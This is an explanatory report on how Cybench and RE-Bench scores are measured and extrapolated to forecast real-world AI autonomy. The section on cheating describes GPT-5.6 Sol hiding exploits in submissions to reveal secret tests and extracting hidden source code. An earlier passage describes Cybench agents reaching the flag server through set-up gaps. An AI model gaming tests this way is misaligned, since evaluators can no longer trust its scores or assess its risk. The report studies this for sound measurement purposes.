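# Forecasting real-world AI autonomy from cybersecurity and machine-learning research benchmarks

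## What the benchmarks test and what a forecast of autonomy has to show

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person choosing each one. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Cybench contains 40 hacking challenges from professional competitions. RE-Bench, from the AI testing organisation METR, contains seven machine-learning engineering problems. Scores on both have risen fast. The best public score on Cybench rose from 35% to 82% in about a year to December 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI.

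Forecasters fit a trend line to scores like these and extend it. Some then use the line to predict when AI will work alone on real tasks, such as breaking into a company's network or running a research project. That prediction needs separate justification, because the benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work hard.

### Agents and scaffolds

By itself, a language model takes in text, produces text and stops. It can write a command but cannot run it, and it keeps no memory between calls. The scaffold is the software around the model that makes up for these limits. It supplies instructions and tools, runs the model's commands, returns the output to the model and determines when to stop.

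The terms "scaffold" and "harness" are not used consistently. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model. People who test agents tend to call both the "scaffold". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a model plus a scaffold. Under either usage, a benchmark score measures the model together with its instructions, tool descriptions and loop.

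### One attempt at a Cybench challenge

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the challenge's author plants a weakness in a program, a website or an encrypted file, and participants try to exploit it to recover a secret string called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) uses 40 such challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Sixteen involve cryptography, eight involve websites, and the rest cover reverse engineering, forensics, software exploitation and miscellaneous topics.

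One of them, MOTP, presents a website that asks for a password and then for several one-time codes. An attempt runs like this:

1. The scaffold gives the model a short instruction, to capture the flag on a named server, and a list of the website's source files.
2. The model writes a reply with its reading of the situation, a plan, a log of past commands and one new command.
3. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated Linux machine stocked with security tools, and returns the output.
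4. The model sees the original instruction and its last three exchanges, and replies again. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 rounds.
5. When the model submits an answer, a program compares it with the real flag. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

To succeed, the agent has to find login details in the source code and a flaw in how the site checks the codes, then use both against the live server. The files it can read hold only a dummy flag. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes a standard agent loop with the same structure, in which the model uses tools until it submits an answer and by default gets one submission.

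The headline Cybench score is the share of challenges that an agent solves in this "unguided" way. Zhang and colleagues also split each challenge into questions that lead towards the flag, which gives two more lenient scores. On MOTP, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions, including the last one, which asks for the flag. That earned it 0.8 for subtask performance and a full point for "subtask-guided" success. No model solved MOTP in its single unguided attempt, so a Cybench percentage means little unless the reader knows which mode produced it.

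Cybench measures a challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The measure predicted what agents could do. In the 2024 tests, agents had some success on 73% of the challenges with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, and none on any harder challenge without guidance. Agents have since solved challenges with much longer first solve times, but the Cybench leaderboard still uses this measure to list the hardest challenge each model has solved.

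First solve times are less precise than they look. HackTheBox, the largest competition, with 17 of the challenges, did not publish them. Zhang and colleagues instead took the eight teams that had solved everything and, for each challenge, used the time from the start of the competition to the earliest solution among those teams. A challenge that these teams left until late therefore looks harder than it was. For MOTP, they had only an announcement 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest. They guessed that the organisers had released the challenge at the four-hour mark and recorded 52 minutes. If the guess is wrong and the challenge was available from the start, the true figure could be more than five times as long.

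First solve times are also biased in the other direction, because they come from the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams, and an ordinary security professional might need many times longer. A first solve time of one hour is therefore a poor estimate of "one hour of expert work". This is a problem when stating an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes with a given probability.

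### One RE-Bench problem and its scale

Each Cybench task has a fixed result, which takes humans varying amounts of time to reach, whereas RE-Bench measures how good a result can be reached in eight hours.

| Problem | What the agent must do | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a model-training script run faster | Log of running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast graphics-chip code for a running sum | Log of running time |
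| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with a scrambled word table | Prediction error on web text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Find the best settings for a large training run from small ones | Error of the chosen model plus error of the forecast |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-predicting model without division or exponentiation | Prediction error on web text |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small old model into a chatbot | Win rate, as another model judges it |
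| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems | Share of 175 problems solved |

In the problem at the top of the table, the agent receives a working script that trains an existing language model further on new examples. It must make the script run as fast as possible without changing what the script does. The agent has up to eight hours per attempt, according to the comparison with RE-Bench in *Infrathon* (2026), a newer benchmark of AI infrastructure work. At the end, a program times the script on 1,000 examples.

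Seconds, prediction errors and win rates do not average. METR therefore rescales every problem so that 0 is the result of the starting code and 1 is a human expert's result. If T stands for running time, the scale for the script problem is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log T_{\text{start}} - \log T_{\text{agent}}}{\log T_{\text{start}} - \log T_{\text{expert}}}$$

Suppose the starting script takes 200 seconds and the expert's takes 50. An agent that reaches 100 seconds scores 0.5, because it has halved the time once and the expert halved it twice. An agent that reaches 25 seconds scores 1.5. Scores above 1 are possible on every problem, and Epoch AI lists estimated maxima from 1.25 to 2.53, with an average of 1.82. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a ceiling of 1.67.

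Because the score is an average, an agent could reach "human level" while falling far short of the expert on most of the benchmark. An agent that scored 2.5 on the two problems with the most headroom and 0.4 on the other five would average exactly 1.

METR gave its human experts eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. The experts could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than unaided experts would reach, as Kwa and colleagues point out. When Kwa and colleagues needed a simple pass mark, they used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

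### How real work differs

Real-world autonomy is the ability to finish open-ended work without human help in real conditions, where the goal may be vague and no automatic check exists. Both benchmarks deliberately differ from this because clear, repeatable scoring requires well-defined tasks.

An agent's goal is fixed in advance in both benchmarks. It has to find a flag in Cybench and improve a given score in RE-Bench. In actual work, deciding what is worth doing is often a large part of the job. Every Cybench challenge also has a solution, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed by writing and running a solution script for each one. Someone who checks a company's network for weaknesses can't be sure there is one to find, and has to decide when to give up.

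Kwa and colleagues name further differences between their test tasks, RE-Bench among them, and real ones. Code scores the test tasks, and no other agents compete or cooperate. The environment changes only when the agent acts on it, whereas a company's defenders may notice an intruder and lock it out. A single mistake rarely does much harm, since a wrong command in a test environment usually wastes only a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person, yet the run would have looked excellent on a count of correct steps.

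The contrast has exceptions. For example, RE-Bench's scaling-law problem requires the agent to ration its computing power, as real researchers must. Overall, though, both benchmarks are still relatively clean.

### Who wants the forecasts

AI companies use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, as Google DeepMind does under its Frontier Safety Framework. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved at machine-learning research but judged it too inconsistent to meet the threshold for that area. To help with such decisions, a forecast has to cover both an agent's best result and how reliably it will perform.

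Governments have a stake too. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) explains why AI research in particular is worth watching: if AI can do the work of improving AI, development could outpace society's ability to adapt, and both company policies and possible legislation depend on whether AI can do this work. Hacking ability matters for defence as well as attack, because an agent that finds weaknesses can also help defenders repair them.

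A test shows what today's model can do. Safeguards, staff and laws take months or years to put in place, so the people responsible for them want to know what future models will be able to do.

### Four links from score to autonomy

The inference from a benchmark trend to real-world autonomy has four links:

1. Past scores are comparable with one another.
2. The trend in them continues.
3. The future score reflects a general ability.
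4. That ability carries over to real work.

The conclusion depends on all four links. If a forecaster gives each link an 80% chance of holding, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41% (0.8⁴). If any link fails, the trend line is no longer evidence about when autonomy will arrive, and it could arrive earlier or later than the extrapolated date.

Two scores are not comparable if something other than the model changed between them. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold using the same model got 62.2%. A forecaster who recorded the lower score for one year and the higher score for the next would mistake an improvement in the surrounding software for a leap in AI ability. A scaffold that helps one model can also hurt another. When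 Zhang and colleagues gave agents a continuous terminal in place of single commands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Cybench rose from 17.5% to 20%, but GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%, in part because GPT-4o kept leaving out the keystroke that makes a terminal run a command.

A trend can also steepen or flatten. The Cybench curve must flatten even if hacking ability keeps growing, because the benchmark has only 40 challenges. Kwa and colleagues expect that training aimed at agents, and later the automation of AI research, would probably speed up progress, while limits on computing power could slow it down. They attribute most of the uncertainty in their extrapolation to such changes and to the gap between test tasks and real ones, but their calculated error bars include neither.

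There is decent evidence that a benchmark score reflects some broader skill. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single common factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' scores across benchmarks. But an agent can also earn points without the skill. While researchers were building Cybench, one agent used a gap in the test set-up to directly access the server that held the flag, and another recovered a flag from leftover cached data. The researchers closed both gaps.

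Memorised answers are harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues note that on another set of hacking challenges, the model Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 finals but scored zero in the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. Cybench's own challenges have been public, with written solutions, since 2024 at the latest, so newer models could have been trained on them.

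Even an agent with a real and general skill may not be able to do the work that skill is used for. In early 2025 METR built an agent that roughly doubled the speed of machine-learning code on a benchmark of graphics-chip programs, but it could not adapt FlashAttention 2, a program written by leading experts, to new constraints. METR warned against concluding that agents could automate this kind of engineering, and estimated that a leading company spends about five engineer-years tuning each new model design. Agents have improved a great deal since, but a benchmark problem is still smaller than that job. Epoch AI makes the same point about RE-Bench, whose problems give quick feedback and involve little parallel work, unlike research on a code base of millions of lines.

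How much messy conditions distort a forecast based on benchmarks depends on whether they only lower agents' performance or also slow its improvement. Kwa and colleagues compared cleaner and messier tasks within their collection. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. If that holds outside the collection, real-world autonomy follows the benchmark trend with a delay, and the forecaster has to estimate that delay.

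## Collecting scores that can be compared

To estimate how far real-world autonomy lags behind a benchmark trend, a forecaster first needs a trend built from scores that rise only when models improve. But published scores also depend on choices made by whoever ran the test, such as how many attempts to allow and how to handle cheating. Some of these choices can double a score or more.

### Which models belong in the series

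Forecasts usually follow the frontier, meaning the best model known at each date. Pimpale and colleagues count a model as on the frontier if no model with an earlier release date scores higher. The tracking site TakeOverBench, which copies the official Cybench leaderboard, lists 16 models released between February 2024 and September 2025, and only seven of them set a new record. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not, because it scored 20% in February 2025 and o3-mini had reached 23% a month earlier. A line fitted to all 16 models would be lower than one fitted to the record-setters, and its slope would depend partly on which weaker models someone happened to test.

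The rule can only select models that have scores. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that it is not a complete record of the most capable models. After its May 2026 update, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If a missing model would have set a record, the frontier looks flat for a while and then jumps.

Some models are not available to the public. Anthropic, for example, restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted cyber defenders. A forecast of what ordinary attackers can do should probably leave such models out, while a forecast about research inside AI companies should include them. The choice between observation and publication dates can also move a data point by several weeks. METR (2026), for example, recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9.

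### Which scaffold

Pimpale and colleagues used a plain scaffold with a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored little more than half as high as the best public scaffold with the same model. The best scaffolds usually give the model more tools or more compute, and many build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

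Pimpale and colleagues dealt with this by keeping two series that differ in elicitation, the effort spent on prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model's best performance. The "low-elicitation" series uses only their own scaffold, so a rise comes from the model. The "high-elicitation" series adds the best results from public leaderboards. It is closer to what people can get out of a model, but the scaffold is different at almost every point.

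Even a fixed scaffold can favour one model over another. Zhang and colleagues saw this on Cybench with both the continuous terminal and web search. Web search raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 15%. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found larger effects in attack-and-defence contests, in which each side protects its own systems while attacking its opponent's. The match between scaffold and model changed results by a factor of up to 2.6.

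METR saw smaller effects when it replaced its testing software in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR ran five models on the same tasks under the old and new software. o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Task scores differed by a statistically significant amount only for o3 and GPT-4o, which both did better under the old software. When METR ran three models on its enlarged task collection, the old and new software gave nearly identical results.

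METR uses different scaffolds for different models. It tries out scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and fixes spurious failures before running the larger test set. This keeps the effort spent on each model roughly constant, even though the software varies, and avoids tuning the scaffold on the test tasks. That seems the better compromise for a series that runs over several years, since a scaffold written for a 2024 model may limit a 2026 one.

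### How large a budget

A token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write on one attempt, a rough measure of the computing it may use. A limit that suits one model can be too low for another. Zhang and colleagues capped output at 2,000 tokens, but o1-preview often returned an empty response, so they raised its limit to 32,768. Pimpale and colleagues allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens, whereas the original Cybench tests allowed 15 rounds.

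Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how the number of rounds allowed affects the success rate when the model stays the same. They ran an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges, including Cybench. Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 improved the success rate, though each extra round helped less than the one before. On 36 test challenges from InterCode CTF, a benchmark built from a contest for high-school students, the single-attempt success rate rose until 40 rounds, then stayed flat up to 80. The agent often got stuck repeating the same command, and long attempts could fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

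With 20 rounds and one attempt, the agent solved 58% of the InterCode test challenges. Eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, cost less than $36 and raised performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline, which puts it above 81%. That budget was enough for 33 attempts of 20 rounds or five attempts of 50. The most effective way to use it was to have the model read its last failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions before trying again. A forecaster who compared the two scores without knowing the budgets would mistake the effect of more computing time for a large advance in the model.

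Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of rounds and attempts until the score plateaus, and publishing evidence that it has. A score at the plateau depends much less on the tester's choice of budget. Testers have to find the plateau again for each model, because a newer model may keep making progress long after an older one would have started to loop.

### How many attempts

Testers often report pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. To estimate it for one challenge, they run the agent $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and calculate

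$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, picked at random from the $n$, all failed. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts, its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@3 is 62%. Its pass@10 is 100%, because only nine attempts failed and any ten must include a success.

Published reports use very different values of $k$. Wei and colleagues list 3 for the Cybench paper, 10 for a British and American government test of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's own report on o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even a small change in $k$ can alter a ranking. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% and GPT-4o scored 12.5% on a single attempt, but the two tied when scored on the best of three attempts.

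Training can also move the two measures in opposite directions. Wei and colleagues trained their model on 33 of its own successful runs. Longer training raised its single-attempt score on the practice challenges but made its attempts more alike, which lowered its score when it was allowed many attempts.

The right value of $k$ depends on the claim being made. An attacker working on a copied file can try as often as they like, and a recovered flag proves that an attempt worked, but a live login page may lock the account after a few failures. Outside hacking, there is often no automatic way to tell which of 30 attempts succeeded. Pass@1 is therefore the safer series for forecasting unsupervised work, with scores at higher values of $k$ recorded separately to show what a patient attacker could achieve.

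### Which challenges, and whose report

Two reports can both give a "Cybench score" but use different sets of challenges. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues include 38 of the 40 challenges. Anthropic runs 35 because of infrastructure constraints, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cybersecurity results in the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview. A model that solves all 35 could score anywhere from 87.5% to 100% on the full 40. If the missing five are hard to set up but not especially hard to solve, the difference is small, but readers can't tell that from the percentage alone.

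Second-hand reports can introduce errors. The website AI World describes Claude Opus 4.6 as reaching about 100% on pass@30, "eventually getting there given enough tries". *Section 3* lists the same result as pass@1. The discrepancy may have arisen because Anthropic ran each challenge 30 times and averaged the results, which measures single-attempt success. An agent with only a 15% chance of solving each challenge on a single attempt would still score over 99% on pass@30. When reports conflict, forecasters should check the developer's own document.

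Outside testers are not fully independent either. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Mythos 5.2. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The most useful series of scores comes from one tester who repeats the same procedure over time. Scores from other sources can fill gaps if the forecaster records each score's scaffold, budget, number of attempts and set of challenges.

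### Cybench from 2024 to its ceiling

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the first Cybench results, in August 2024, by solving seven of the 40 challenges. Within two years the benchmark was saturated, meaning that the best agents' scores were so high that they no longer separated one agent from another.

| Model | Release | Score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% | 40 challenges, one attempt, 15 rounds | Zhang and colleagues |
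| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% | Official leaderboard | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% | 35 challenges, pass@1 | *Section 3* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% | 35 challenges, pass@1 | *Section 3* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | 35 challenges, pass@1 | *Section 3* |

The 34-point jump in autumn 2025 coincides with changes in both the source and the challenge set, so some of it may be unrelated to the model. The overall rise is far too large for these changes to explain.

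Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 called Cybench "no longer useful for tracking capability progression", as quoted by AI World. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 have the same Cybench score, yet Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Mythos ahead on METR's time horizon. A score of 100% gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. If a forecaster enters it as an ordinary data point, the fitted curve will level off in 2026 even if hacking ability is still growing as fast as before.

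Saturation makes recorded scores less reliable well before the top score reaches 100%, because only a few tasks are still hard enough to be informative. In METR's original collection, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. METR raised the number of long tasks to 31, which cut the ratio to 2.3. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, and by May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

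Adding harder tasks lets a test measure more capable models but also changes what it measures. After the January 2026 revision, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times GPT-4's on the old test and 59 times on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's new estimate with GPT-4's old one would give a ratio of 25, which is wrong for either test.

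To link scores from two versions of a test, a forecaster needs models that were run on both. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some older ones were no longer available. In March 2026, it also corrected a modelling mistake that had affected its published figures. Forecasters who copy a score should therefore record the test version and the date they copied it.

### What happened to RE-Bench

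RE-Bench has fewer public scores. In METR's first published results, from November 2024, whether the best agents beat human experts depended on the time allowed. The agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem. The experts narrowly led with eight hours, and scored about twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

Pimpale and colleagues later used METR's scores for eight models. They built a high-elicitation series for Cybench but could not build one for RE-Bench, because there were no public results from heavily tuned scaffolds. The RE-Bench problems are now part of METR's time-horizon collection, which also includes many shorter software tasks and has a ceiling on the ability it can measure.

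METR's evidence on the newest models comes from other tests. Its view that Claude Mythos 5.2 is a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on automatically checkable tasks rests mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task about training a small language model faster, and on information from Anthropic. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a revised set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the added tasks would take humans far longer than the original ones and are more open-ended. A forecaster can't put these results on the RE-Bench scale, where 1 is a human expert's score, without models that have been tested on both RE-Bench and the other tasks.

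### Leaked solutions and broken tasks

Zhang and colleagues chose recent challenges so that the models would not have trained on the solutions. The training data for every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended in December 2023, and nearly half of the 40 challenges appeared after that. Nearly all the successes came on challenges newer than the model's training data, so memorised solutions probably explain little of the 2024 results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top scorer, is harder to judge because its training data ran to April 2024.

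That check no longer works, because all 40 challenges now predate current models' training cutoffs. An agent with web search might also find the published solutions during the test. Memory can't fully explain the perfect scores, since AI World reports that Mythos Preview also found thousands of severe flaws in production software. But nobody can tell from a 100% score how much of it is recall. Partly for this reason, METR keeps some of its tasks private and runs them only with model providers that agree not to retain the data.

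Faulty tasks lower scores. Wei and colleagues found that 10 of the 100 InterCode challenges were impossible for their agent. Seven needed servers that had gone offline, two had the flag in images that a text-only agent could not see, and one lacked a necessary file. An agent that solved 81 challenges would score 81% on the full set and 90% once the impossible ones were removed. Servers going offline is a particular problem for a long series of scores, because newer models then take a harder test than earlier ones did.

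Broken tasks distort high scores the most. If two of 40 challenges are unsolvable, a score of 50% is only slightly too low, but an agent that scores 95% has solved every solvable challenge. METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53 in its January 2026 revision, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were easy to cheat on.

### Cheating, and three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

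METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within its expected limits. It runs each task six times, uses software and human readers to search the runs for suspicious behaviour, and has several people review the flagged ones. By default, METR counts a cheating run as a failure.

Cheating was already common in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases. Cheating had a modest effect on the recorded scores at first, but in June 2026 it made the measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted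 hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

All three figures come from a single model on a single set of tasks, yet the highest is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

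Counting runs in which a model cheated as failures assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be false. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do and gives a result far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Dropping them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

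METR believes that the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason not to treat any of these figures as a fixed property of the model. A tester who forbids a shortcut more clearly might get a different time horizon even if the model's ability is unchanged.

For a long series of scores, METR's standard rule is still the most practical choice, because METR scored earlier models the same way. The forecaster should record the rate of cheating beside each score and fit the trend both with and without the affected models. If the two fits differ, the forecast should be the range between them.

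METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge one model's risk, but the result can't also be used as evidence for the trend. Plotting GPT-5.6 Sol at the value predicted by the trend would add no information to a forecast.

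## Forecasting a benchmark score and checking the forecast

No agent can solve more than 100% of a set of challenges, so a straight line through benchmark scores eventually reaches impossible values. Forecasters therefore fit an S-curve, which starts flat, steepens and levels off near the maximum. Choosing the horizontal axis is harder. It could be release date, the computing power used in training, or a broader measure of each model's ability. Pimpale and colleagues tried six combinations on past data, then published forecasts for January 2026 on Cybench, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. That month has passed, so anyone can now check the forecasts.

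### Six ways to predict a score

The S-curve is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In a one-step method, the forecaster fits it directly to the scores:

$$y = \sigma(ax + b)$$

Here *y* is the benchmark score and *x* is either the model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The fit determines *a*, which sets the curve's steepness, and *b*, which shifts it left or right. Pimpale and colleagues used only frontier models for this fit. For RE-Bench, they scaled the curve to their assumed maximum score of 1.67.

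Raw compute figures are hard to compare across models. Developers often train a small model on far more data than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The researchers therefore used a published scaling law to convert each model's compute into the smallest amount that should give the same quality.

A two-step method puts a measure of general capability, *z*, between the input and the score:

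$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

The forecaster first extends a straight line to predict the general capability of future frontier models, then uses an S-curve to convert that capability into a benchmark score. The forecaster fits the line to frontier models only but fits the S-curve to every model, assuming that general capability relates to score in the same way for strong and weak models.

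Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of general capability. One is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site calculates the ratings from these votes, using a system borrowed from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

The other measure is the first principal component, or PC-1, of a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. PC-1 is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so PC-1 works as a general score. Two inputs (date or compute) and three routes (direct, through Elo or through PC-1) make six methods.

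Substituting the straight line into the S-curve gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is another S-curve in *x*. The one-step method can therefore produce every shape that the two-step method can, but the two-step method can use more data. A frontier model that nobody has run on Cybench still helps fit the line if it has an Elo rating, and a weak model with a Cybench score still helps fit the S-curve.

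### The backtest

Backtesting means fitting a method to older data and predicting later results that are already known. Pimpale and colleagues backtested forecasting methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, using scores on six benchmarks of skills such as following instructions, mathematics and answering science questions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size, then predicted the scores of each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups.

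The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) for frontier models. An error of 0.1 corresponds to about 10 percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Predicting PC-1 from the date and then the score from PC-1 worked best, and using Elo in place of PC-1 was almost as accurate. Both methods beat fitting the score directly to dates. Predicting Elo from compute and then the score from Elo did worst. The use of Elo probably didn't cause that error, because the S-curve missed by only 0.080 across all models when it was given their actual Elo ratings.

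Release date may predict well because it reflects both larger training runs and better algorithms, while compute reflects only the size of the run. The contribution of better algorithms is large but poorly measured. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but its results for three families of models range from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

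The ranking of the six methods is less reliable than it looks in the table. Only frontier models count towards the errors, and four groups of nine or ten models contain few of those. Some test windows covered just two months, whereas the published forecasts extended about a year ahead. The six benchmarks also consist mostly of short-answer questions rather than tasks that take an agent many steps. The gap between 0.082 and 0.095 is therefore too small to rank the methods with much confidence.

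### Why they chose Elo

Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which uses Elo ratings, because they could apply it to the newest models. PC-1 needs each model's scores on a common set of benchmarks, and those scores are often missing for closed models. But almost every publicly available frontier model had an Elo rating. Elo also has no ceiling, whereas PC-1 stops rising once models saturate its benchmarks.

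Compute was even less practical, because public estimates are often missing for the models that matter most to a forecaster. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record for 62 selected AI systems. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had an estimate of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every one released in 2026.

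Elo also has drawbacks. A rating only has meaning relative to the other models in the pool, so "an Elo of 1,400 next year" has to mean 1,400 relative to today's models. Chatbot Arena voters also judge answers in a chat, not an agent's work. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have ratings of 1285 and 1284, so an S-curve based on Elo has to predict nearly the same benchmark score for both. Yet with the same plain scaffold, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench and Claude solved 20%. On SWE-bench Verified, they scored 21% and 33%.

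Short tests of agent skills might predict such differences better. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability for *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. They also found that a test of about 10 steps could track benchmarks that take hundreds. But they tried several tests, so the best correlation will overstate how well that test would predict scores for new models. Their forecasts of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars.

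### A worked forecast in log-odds

A forecaster can do a rough version of the one-step method by hand with log-odds. The log-odds of a score *y* is

$$\text{logit}(y) = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$$

Converting scores to log-odds undoes the logistic function, so an S-curve in the score becomes a straight line. Log-odds are 0 at a score of 50%, negative below that and positive above it.

At the end of 2024, the organisers of a forecasting survey gave the best Cybench score as 35%. A year later it was 82%. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.14, from −0.62 to 1.52. Another year at the same pace would bring it to 3.65, which the logistic function converts to a score of about 97%.

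The calculation is simple, but the answer hardly depends on the data. The 35% was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, and Pimpale and colleagues got only 20% from the same model with their plain scaffold. The baseline was also out of date. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, who ran the survey, later learned that the American government's AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. Each starting point implies a different pace:

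| Score at the end of 2024 | Rise in log-odds during 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.90 | 99% |
| 35% | 2.14 | 97% |
| 45% | 1.72 | 96% |

The fastest of these rates is almost 70% higher than the slowest, but the forecasts differ by about one challenge out of 40. Even if progress stopped almost completely, the score would stay above 80%. Even a correct forecast would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether hacking ability is speeding up or slowing down.

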